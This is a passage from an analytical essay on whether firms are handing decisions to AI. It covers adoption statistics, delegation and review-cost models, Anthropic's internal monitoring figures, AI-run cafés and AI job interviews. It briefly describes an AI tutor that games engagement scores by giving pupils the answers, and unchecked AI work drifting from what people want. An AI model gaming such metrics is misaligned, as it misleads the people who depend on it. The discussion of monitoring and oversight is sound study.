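None of this guarantees that people will use a product. Microsoft has every means of promoting Copilot to its own employees, yet its rollout there lost momentum until engineers studied how salespeople worked and redesigned it around them. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports this account from a Microsoft executive speaking at an event. Customers also turn down expensive models. Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived,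 according to Willison's (2026) summary of an August Financial Times report. Anthropic's annualised revenue had still risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. One-dollar deals cannot produce revenue on that scale, so many customers must want the product enough to pay for it.

The clearest sign that workers want AI without being pushed is that they use tools their employer never bought. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 per cent of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft had an interest in that result, because it suggests that employers should buy an approved product. Vendors also had some influence, since a free chatbot is a form of marketing, but no manager had told these people to use one.

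Vendors push AI, but buyers also seek it out, and for different reasons. An employee who has a chatbot draft her reports without telling anyone wants help with her own work, while a director who orders a department to automate is often giving away other people's decisions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent. Limits on bundling and giveaways would help slow the shift to AI if vendors were its main cause, but they would do little to deter a board that wants a smaller payroll.

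### Why a user might delegate too much

Even a user who chooses freely can delegate more to an AI than she would if she knew how reliable it was. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), an economics paper dated 30 November, models a single vendor that sells to users who differ in how much they gain from delegating. Each product has a price, an autonomy ceiling and an interface. The ceiling is the largest share of a task the AI may do by itself. The interface includes the templates, activity logs, permission settings and approval controls through which the user directs the AI.

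A user who keeps control of a task gets a payoff of 1. If she delegates it and the AI makes no errors, she gets *x*, which is more than 1 and varies by user. Errors reduce this payoff by an average of 1/(κθ*I*), where κ is the general precision of the technology, *I* is the richness of the interface and θ is the AI's reliability on this task. The user does not know θ. The AI has a private estimate of it and either declines the task or offers to continue, after which she chooses how much to delegate.

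The disagreement arises because the AI's payoff counts the quality of the delegated work but not the 1 that the user gives up by delegating. The AI therefore offers to continue whenever *x* − 1/(κθ*I*) is above 0, while a fully informed user would delegate only when it is above 1.

Suppose *x* is 2, precision times interface richness is 1, and reliability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2. The product allows full autonomy.

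| Reliability (θ) | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from keeping control | Informed user's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Delegate |

The AI offers to continue throughout this range, so the user learns nothing from its offer. She has to go by the average gain from delegating, which is 1 − (ln 4)/1.5, or about 0.08. She therefore delegates everything, including the third of cases with reliability below 1, which she would have kept had she known. If she could see the reliability of each case, her average gain would be about 0.20, an improvement larger than the 0.08 she gains by delegating everything.

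A modest upgrade can also move her from keeping every case to delegating every case. If precision times interface richness were 0.8 instead of 1, the average gain would be negative and she would delegate nothing. Real firms can move more gradually by starting with easy cases, but this user can't tell which cases are easy.

Caro-Burnett's main result is that the most profitable range of products gives readier users both more autonomy and richer controls. The simplest version of the proof assumes that users do not become scarcer as readiness rises, which is doubtful in a young market, but readier users still get both without that assumption if the technology is precise enough. The vendor limits autonomy in its cheaper products partly because customers who would have paid for the advanced version might otherwise buy the basic one.

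User demand seems to drive this more than vendor pressure, because the users who gain most from delegation buy the most of it. But the user cannot tell from the vendor's richer controls how reliable the AI will be on her current task. Caro-Burnett suggests rewarding the AI for passing work back when a person would do it better, as a hospital might do with software that reviews insurance claims. In the example, the user would then pay up to 0.20 for the product instead of 0.08, so a vendor could profit from an AI that did less.

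Charging for use would weaken that incentive, because a vendor paid by the token, the unit in which vendors meter AI use, loses revenue whenever its AI passes a task back. Caro-Burnett recounts a remark by Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should cause concern if they spend less than half that on tokens. The paper leaves this kind of pricing to future work. Its model also has no rival vendor, and its users do not lose their skills by delegating, so it offers little evidence about the later links of the chain.

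To check whether real products pair autonomy with a rich interface, Caro-Burnett used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rate 35 AI systems from documents collected on 7 and 8 May 2026. Each system was rated from 0 to 1 on eight features of autonomy and eight of interface richness. Anthropic's ordinary chatbot scored about 0.3 on both, while its programming agent, Claude Code, scored 0.90 for autonomy and 0.81 for interface. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 across all 35 systems and 0.90 among the 14 general commercial products. Some specialised products did not fit the pattern. Medical documentation software, for example, scored 0.84 for interface but only 0.49 for autonomy.

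This is more an illustration than a test. Caro-Burnett chose the systems to show variety, some entries are general categories instead of named products, and some product features count towards both scores, which pushes the correlation up. The documents also describe only what a system may do. A bank could buy a highly autonomous agent and still send every application to an officer.

### What adoption figures count

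Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a fifth to more than two thirds. The lower figures come mostly from official statistics, including those of the OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) quotes the OECD figures. The latest figures from the US Census Bureau's survey appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, and in Willison's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a higher estimate, based on businesses that pay for AI.

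| Source | Firms | Date | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, via World Economic Forum | Countries with data | 2025 | 20.2% |
| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more workers | 2025 | 20.0% |
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | All US businesses surveyed | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, via Willison | US businesses with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| FRED Blog | US businesses that paid for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% |
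| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four rich countries | Early 2026 | 69% |

Much of the gap comes from which firms are included and what counts as use. The FRED Blog's figure appears to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may adopt software faster than other firms. The Census Bureau's survey includes very small businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks.

Measured use also depends on how the question is worded. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Bureau first asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. When the Bureau asked instead about any business function, the share jumped to about 18 per cent without a matching change in what firms did. Since then, there has been real and rapid growth. Kent Applied's figures,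 which use the broader question, rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent eleven months later. The OECD's share more than doubled in two years, from 8.7 per cent in 2023.

AI use can be widespread but shallow. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months.

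The larger problem is that figures on AI use don't show whether a person or the AI makes the decisions. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to write photo captions counts as one user, and so does an insurer that lets an AI agent settle claims. The figures can also miss people affected by AI decisions. If a bank's AI refuses the bakery a loan, the bakery is affected whether or not it uses AI itself.

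Asking firms who signs off each decision would only partly solve this, because the answer would show only who has formal authority. In the World Economic Forum article, Tony Bader, an executive at Innovative Solutions, wants firms to also examine what the system ranked, filtered or set as the default. A survey would have to ask about these things too.

### Telling advice from decisions

The closest official data suggest that AI is still mostly used to assist workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census Bureau paper, reports that about two thirds of American firms using AI in late 2025 and early 2026 used it mainly to augment workers' tasks. About a third did not, and a manager answering a survey may describe AI as assisting employees who feel they are being instructed by it.

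AI companies can directly observe how people use their models. For its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) used Claude to read and classify a sample of its anonymised conversations with users. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and as augmentation if the user learns something, works through several versions or gets feedback. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as one of augmentation.

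In January 2025 augmentation led automation by 56 per cent to 41. Automation had overtaken it by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. It still sees a long-run trend towards automation, whose share was higher in November than in January.

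By contrast, most traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software is automated, as one would expect when a program sends the request. Office and administrative work made up 13 per cent of this traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points since August. Anthropic infers that firms increasingly use Claude to automate routine work such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling.

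Neither category measures judgement. Translating a letter into French counts as automation but takes no decision away from anyone who matters to the scenario. If a manager discusses with Claude whether to dismiss an employee, asks for several rounds of feedback and then does what it recommends, the conversation counts as augmentation, although it could displace far more judgement. The swing back towards augmentation therefore doesn't show that people have taken decisions back. The figures also cover only one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming, and they predate the agents of 2026.

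The evidence from finance is more direct. Maik Taro Wehmeyer is chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. He described to Newsweek's Mills how an insurer can process a claim. An agent reads the documents and compares them with the customer's cover, and then the insurer's existing rules are applied. Routine claims go through automatically, and unusual ones go to a person. Firms often start with a narrow group of simple cases and expand it as the agent proves accurate.

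Here AI has moved from giving advice to taking part in decisions that no person makes case by case. How much judgement this displaces depends on the cases. Paying a claim that plainly meets the policy's terms takes little judgement, and people wrote the terms. Deciding which claims are routine takes more, and the insurer changes which claims count as routine each time it expands automation. Wehmeyer warns that leaders may watch the share of cases handled without a person because it is easy to measure, even as the system approves bad loans. He wants people to keep the power to approve and reverse rule changes.

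Wehmeyer sells this kind of software and gave no figures for how many insurers work this way. His account and the hiring models show that the third link already holds for some consequential decisions, but they don't show how many.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is one of the few attempts to measure how far AI leads work inside a company. It covers how much research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26 per cent of the research and development work in August 2026, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous.

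The rating scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from work without AI, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, an AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled its work records, messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels on the scale.

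An AI therefore rated its own share of the work. A separate Claude may repeat the first one's mistakes, since even models from different companies often make the same errors. Written records may also omit part of the human contribution, such as two researchers agreeing over lunch to drop a project. The direction of change is more certain than the exact figure, because such errors could not easily explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

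Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up research, which is related to but different from how much research AI leads.

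Leading a task is also different from choosing its aim. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry about AI leadership as a worry that AI will make consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But Claude could lead a project, in the sense of carrying out most of it, after a researcher had chosen the question.

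An earlier internal experiment came closer to testing judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* adds that the researcher went on to take a wrong turn in these sessions. The comparison was therefore easier for Claude, because the human choice was already known to be poor. The scores cannot show that Claude would choose better on an ordinary day, though the improvement between models is still informative. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

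Anthropic describes Claude's work as supervised, but software does most of the monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automated system had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitoring software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach human reviewers. Researchers also see the results of the work they assign, but people review very few of the individual steps.

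### How wrong the forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), published on 24 October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and most company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

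The largest forecasting errors were about what AI can do. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them in September 2026.

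Forecasts of AI use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now, and there have been none. This fits the slow-diffusion argument, though rapid growth in spending suggests that the delay may not last.

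A similar exercise supports Todd's broad picture. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a scenario they had co-written, which predicted especially fast progress. They estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. Even this scenario was therefore closer to the truth than most of the cautious forecasts.

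Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses the scenario because AI is not yet capable enough. They are weaker evidence about whether AI is displacing human judgement, because we can learn little from a mathematics score or a revenue total about who sets a bank's lending policy. The most relevant forecast was about tasks that AI assists with, but a person can accept help with every task and still make all the decisions.

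## Whether competition rewards firms that drop human review

An insurer that lets an AI agent pay claims without human review saves the reviewers' wages but leaves the agent's mistakes uncaught. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose to firms that give it up. That depends largely on whether a firm saves more in wages than it has to pay for its share of the losses from the agent's mistakes.

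### A rule for dropping review

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, *p* the probability that the AI gets it wrong, *L* the loss an error causes, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on the firm instead of on its customers or anyone else. If reviewers catch every error, the firm gains by dropping review whenever

*s* × *p* × *L* < *c*.

Suppose the AI makes an error in 1 per cent of cases, each error costs $2,000, and a review costs $6. Errors then cost $20 per case on average. The firm saves money by dropping review if it bears less than 30 per cent of the loss, since 30 per cent of $20 is $6. As the AI improves, that threshold rises:

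| Error rate | Average loss per case | Dropping review pays if the firm bears less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $40 | 15% |
| 1% | $20 | 30% |
| 0.5% | $10 | 60% |
| 0.3% | $6 | 100% |
| 0.1% | $2 | Pays even if it bears everything |

Higher liability makes a firm keep human review until the error rate is lower, but there is still a point at which dropping review saves the firm money. A firm that bears 30 per cent of losses keeps its reviewers until the error rate falls below 1 per cent. If a court doubled the firm's share, it would keep them until the rate fell below 0.5 per cent, and with full liability until 0.3 per cent. Below 0.3 per cent, review costs more than all the errors it prevents, whoever pays for them, so dropping it makes sense. Dropping review does harm when the error rate is above 0.3 per cent but low enough for the firm to profit. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent,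 a firm that bears 30 per cent of losses saves $6 per case by dropping review and pays $3 for errors, while other people pay $7. The firm gains $3 per case, but the net loss to everyone, including the firm, is $4.

If dropping human review saves a firm $3 per case, a rival that kept its reviewers would have to accept $3 less profit on each case or charge $3 more. That competitive pressure matters a great deal if a case earns $5 and hardly at all if it earns $500.

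Firms can usually choose to review only some cases. Suppose the firm bears half of all losses, the error rate is back at 1 per cent, and the firm can pick out a risky tenth of its cases that contains 60 per cent of the errors. Reviewing everything costs $6 per case, and reviewing nothing costs the firm $10 per case in errors. Reviewing only the risky tenth costs $4.60 per case, made up of 60 cents for review and $4 for missed errors. Competition would then push firms towards reviewing one case in ten rather than none, much as insurers already send only unusual claims to a person. A person or software would still have to decide which cases are risky.

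Two of the rule's simplifications overstate the value of review to the firm. Real reviewers miss things, and one who catches only half the errors is worth half as much, which at a 1 per cent error rate raises the threshold from 30 to 60 per cent. The rule also assumes the firm can pay for all the losses it causes. Suppose the AI makes no errors in 99 years out of 100, and in the hundredth gets all of the firm's 100,000 cases wrong. The average loss is still $20 per case, but it comes all at once, as $200 million. A firm with assets of $20 million can pay only a tenth of that, so even if the law makes it fully liable, its owners expect to lose $2 per case by dropping review and save $6. They would also look like better managers for decades, because dropping review saves $600,000 every year until the bad one. Errors this closely linked are an extreme case, but a firm that runs every decision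 through one model risks making the same mistake many times.

Finally, a firm can apply the rule only if it can measure how often its decisions are wrong. An insurer can check whether a paid claim met the policy's terms, but the invented bank has no similar way to check whether it should keep lending in a struggling town. Its directors therefore cannot work out what a review of that decision is worth. A firm that cuts everything it cannot justify in dollars may cut this kind of review first.

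### Cheap work and expensive checking

The rule takes the cost of review as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how that cost might change as AI spreads. They argue that an economy full of AI agents is limited by the human time available to check their work, and that firms will increasingly go ahead without checking.

Every task in the model has two costs. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, whereas an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether she chose well. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as part of the cost because someone remains answerable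 for any undetected error until then. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an experienced checker can often predict the outcome without waiting.

Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. They check the result only when checking costs less than their budget for it, which corresponds roughly to *s* × *p* × *L* in the simple rule. This gives four zones of work:

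| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first AI products to sell widely, such as chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, were in the safe industrial zone, because users could judge the output in seconds. Drafting a bank's lending policy would probably be in the runaway risk zone, because an agent can write one for a few dollars, but the bank will not know for years whether it was good.

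A hypothetical example shows how unchecked AI work can come to exceed checked AI work. Half of all tasks are worth automating, half are worth checking, and the two properties are unrelated, so AI does 25 per cent of all tasks with a check and 25 per cent without one. If cheaper computing then raises the share worth automating to 80 per cent, while a loss of experience lowers the share worth checking to 40 per cent, checked AI work grows to 32 per cent of all tasks and unchecked AI work grows to 48 per cent.

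In the model, unchecked work is harmful to the extent that it departs from what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks useful until the consequences arrive. One of their examples is an AI tutor that keeps pupils satisfied by giving them the answers, so its engagement scores are excellent but the children learn little. The firm that deploys such a system collects the revenue at once, while other people bear much of the later harm.

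The loss of experience comes from the "missing junior loop". People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the routine work that beginners used to learn on. Suppose people spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work and 10 per cent on deliberate practice, and experience fades at 10 per cent a year. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 5. If AI takes half of the routine work, the stock eventually settles at 3, and checking a task costs two thirds more. The decline is slow. After ten years checking costs about a third more, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors would save money for most of a decade before it noticed much. Tripling practice time to 30 per cent would prevent the decline.

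Each correction a senior expert makes to an AI system becomes training data that helps automate more of her job. She could refuse the work, but refusing achieves nothing if a competitor with similar knowledge accepts it.

Catalini and colleagues see two possible outcomes. In a "hollow economy," measured output booms, but much of it benefits no one, and people lose control of what the machines are doing. In an "augmented economy," society pays for enough checking to keep up, with better monitoring tools, simulated practice for beginners, and rules that make firms pay for the damage they cause.

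### What the model assumes

Several of the most striking results in Catalini and colleagues' model follow directly from its equations. AI eventually automates every task because the model divides a task's difficulty by computing power, which grows without limit. Experience falls because only routine work and practice build it. The model assumes that people learn nothing from checking AI's work, which seems wrong for a senior lawyer who reads fifty AI-drafted contracts a week and finds out which ones caused trouble. If people learned even half as much from checking work as from doing it, experience would fall less.

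The model also assumes that an AI system drifts away from what people want whenever automation outpaces checking. If AI systems kept doing what people want without supervision, unchecked work would do no harm, and firms that dropped review would be more efficient.

Much also depends on whether AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will try it because it is so cheap, but they impose a large penalty for shared blind spots, which they do not estimate from data. Kim and colleagues found that language models share some errors, which supports having some penalty. But the overlap was only partial, so in many cases a second model would avoid the first one's exact mistake, for a fraction of a reviewer's wage.

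The core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given, so it also does not calculate which of the two economies will arrive. The hollow economy describes where the pressures would lead if nobody responded to them.

Some evidence supports the junior part of the argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whom Catalini and colleagues cite, found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work. We would expect to see this at the start of a missing junior loop. It would take another ten or fifteen years to learn whether those occupations run short of people who can check the AI's work.

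### Why a firm might keep a person in charge

In an older model, firms have a selfish reason to leave decisions with people. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority by having an AI investigate projects instead of the superior. As in the original, the employee must make an effort to find good projects, and her preferred project differs somewhat from the firm's. The firm decides in advance whether she or the AI has the final say, and the other reports any findings.

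If the AI has the final say, a human reviewer's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. That happens less often as the AI improves, so she looks less. Athey and colleagues compare her to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. She looks harder if she has the final say, because her own discoveries then always count.

To put numbers on this, let the firm's favourite project be worth 1 to it and the employee's favourite 0.9, and let the firm's favourite give her half of what she would get from her own. With a simple assumption about the cost of effort, she finds the answer 80 per cent of the time when there is no AI, and the firm earns 0.72 on average. With an AI the results are:

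| AI finds the answer | Employee finds it, if AI decides | Employee finds it, if she decides | Firm earns, if AI decides | Firm earns, if she decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 56% | 68% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 32% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 8% | 44% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A firm whose AI finds the answer 60 per cent of the time gains almost nothing by letting the AI decide, because the employee then all but stops searching for the answer herself. The firm does better by leaving the decision to her and giving her the AI to fall back on. With the weakest AI, it would do best to use no AI. Athey and colleagues show that a firm might even choose a less reliable AI than it could afford, or one that recommends things the employee dislikes, to keep her working.

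In a market of such firms, competition would reward the ones that kept people in charge, but this advantage disappears in the last row. Once the AI's chance of finding the firm's favourite reaches 0.9, the value of the employee's favourite, the firm should always let the AI decide. The AI has to be more reliable to displace employees whose aims are close to the firm's. Even where the employee keeps the final say, the share of cases in which she finds the answer falls from 68 to 44 per cent as the AI improves.

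The model also leaves out any saving from dismissing the employee, who costs the firm the same whoever decides. At 60 per cent reliability, leaving her in charge brings in about 0.05 more than letting the AI decide. But a firm that could replace her with the AI alone would earn 0.60 without her, so she is worth keeping at that reliability if she costs less than 0.17. At 90 per cent reliability she adds less than 0.01, whoever decides. Athey and colleagues have found a real drawback to handing authority to the AI, but it protects people's jobs and authority only while the AI often fails to find the answer.

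### People, AI and both together

Both models leave open how much a person adds to an AI's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the evidence from before today's systems. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI and in content-creation tasks.

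Comparing a human and software working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. If a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, the software 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent, the pair counts as a loss even though the software has helped the doctor a great deal. But a firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers faces the same comparison. In the example, the doctor costs money and makes the result worse, so competition would reward a clinic for removing her from those cases even if the clinic bore all the losses from errors.

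The experiments are too old for their averages to be a good guide to current systems. People added most on tasks where they were better than the AI, and that pattern may still hold. If it does, it is a problem for anyone relying on human review, because there are fewer such tasks now than in 2023. An average success rate can also understate a reviewer's value, since someone who wrongly overrules the software twenty times but prevents one disaster lowers the average and may still be worth employing.

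Later work on medical diagnosis found a larger role for people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and machines made different kinds of errors. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors improved the group's diagnoses, and so did adding a doctor to a group of AI models.

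If three diagnosticians are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time, but only 80 per cent if they always make the same mistakes. A doctor who is less accurate than the software can therefore still improve the result, provided she makes mistakes on different cases. She may lose that advantage if she reads the software's answer before forming her own view. Independent opinions also cost more than a quick look at a finished answer, so under the review rule a hospital might pay for them to avoid missing a cancer, but a call centre probably wouldn't.

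### Job interviews by AI

Laboratory comparisons leave out wages, customers and staff turnover. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines for 43 large American and European clients. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. It received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that went directly to a person or to the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

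The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse than human interviewers, but it did better. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. Most of these gains came from the extra offers. But even among people who had accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely both to start and to still be employed after a month, so recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. In the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gain to the AI's consistency. It covers the required topics more reliably than a large staff of recruiters, whose questions vary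 from day to day, and it still adapts to the applicant.

Given the choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI interviewer, although 5 per cent of those who got an AI interview ended it because they did not want to talk to a machine. The share of applicants reporting gender discrimination fell from 5.98 to 3.30 per cent. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

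The experiment is useful here because the company kept human review. The AI conducted some of the interviews, but in every group a recruiter studied the interview and a standardised test and then decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters adjusted when the AI had interviewed an applicant, giving less weight to the interview and more to the language test than they did with applicants they had met themselves.

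eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one led by a person. This is probably because recruiters who led interviews reviewed only their own and already knew what the applicant had said. Using AI reduced the work of interviewing but increased the work of reviewing, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. The company could next look for savings in the recruiter's review. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, notes that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, but that machine screening could turn into selection by AI. The experiment did not test whether that step would be profitable, because no group of applicants had an AI make the final decision.

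### Businesses that AI runs

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has opened businesses in which AI agents make the decisions. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. People do the physical work. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

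A café run by Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini, opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Andon Labs gave the agent $21,000 and told it to run the café at a profit. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona's purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders were dropping out of Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

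The baristas at a Stockholm café started by an AI called Mona ended up reviewing its orders, although nobody had given them authority over purchasing. They could see what arrived, and telling Mona about a mistake took almost no effort. Mona once ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of this and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where staff displayed Mona's strangest orders to customers.

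The café took roughly $200 a day in its first weeks, and trade has not improved. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, published on 12 November, that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) found board games, tote bags and books about AI on sale there in April. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Few managers would have tolerated that record for so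 long, so Luna's poor memory may have kept the employee in the job longer. A visitor in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

These results count against the idea that firms must already give up human decisions to survive, at least in small shops, but they are weak evidence about what comes next. Plenty of cafés with human managers lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs did not run a comparable café with a human manager and the same budget. Better record-keeping could also fix the problem of forgetting past orders. A person checking the order book each week would have caught the glove and napkin orders for much less than those orders cost. By the simple rule, review would therefore have paid for itself in these shops, though it probably would not have brought in more customers.

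Other owners may soon provide a better test. *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* (유, 2026), a Korean news report from 29 November, said that Andon Labs had opened a waiting list for businesses that want its AI to run them. Owners who join will risk their own money and will drop the system if it costs them more than a manager would.

### When the losses come back to the firm

Zillow, an American property website, risked a great deal of its own money when it used an algorithm to price homes that it then bought and resold. The algorithm kept overvaluing homes as the market shifted, and the business, Zillow Offers, collapsed in 2021. Catalini and colleagues cite it as an early example of hidden risk from unchecked output, though they do not say how much Zillow's staff checked the algorithm's prices.

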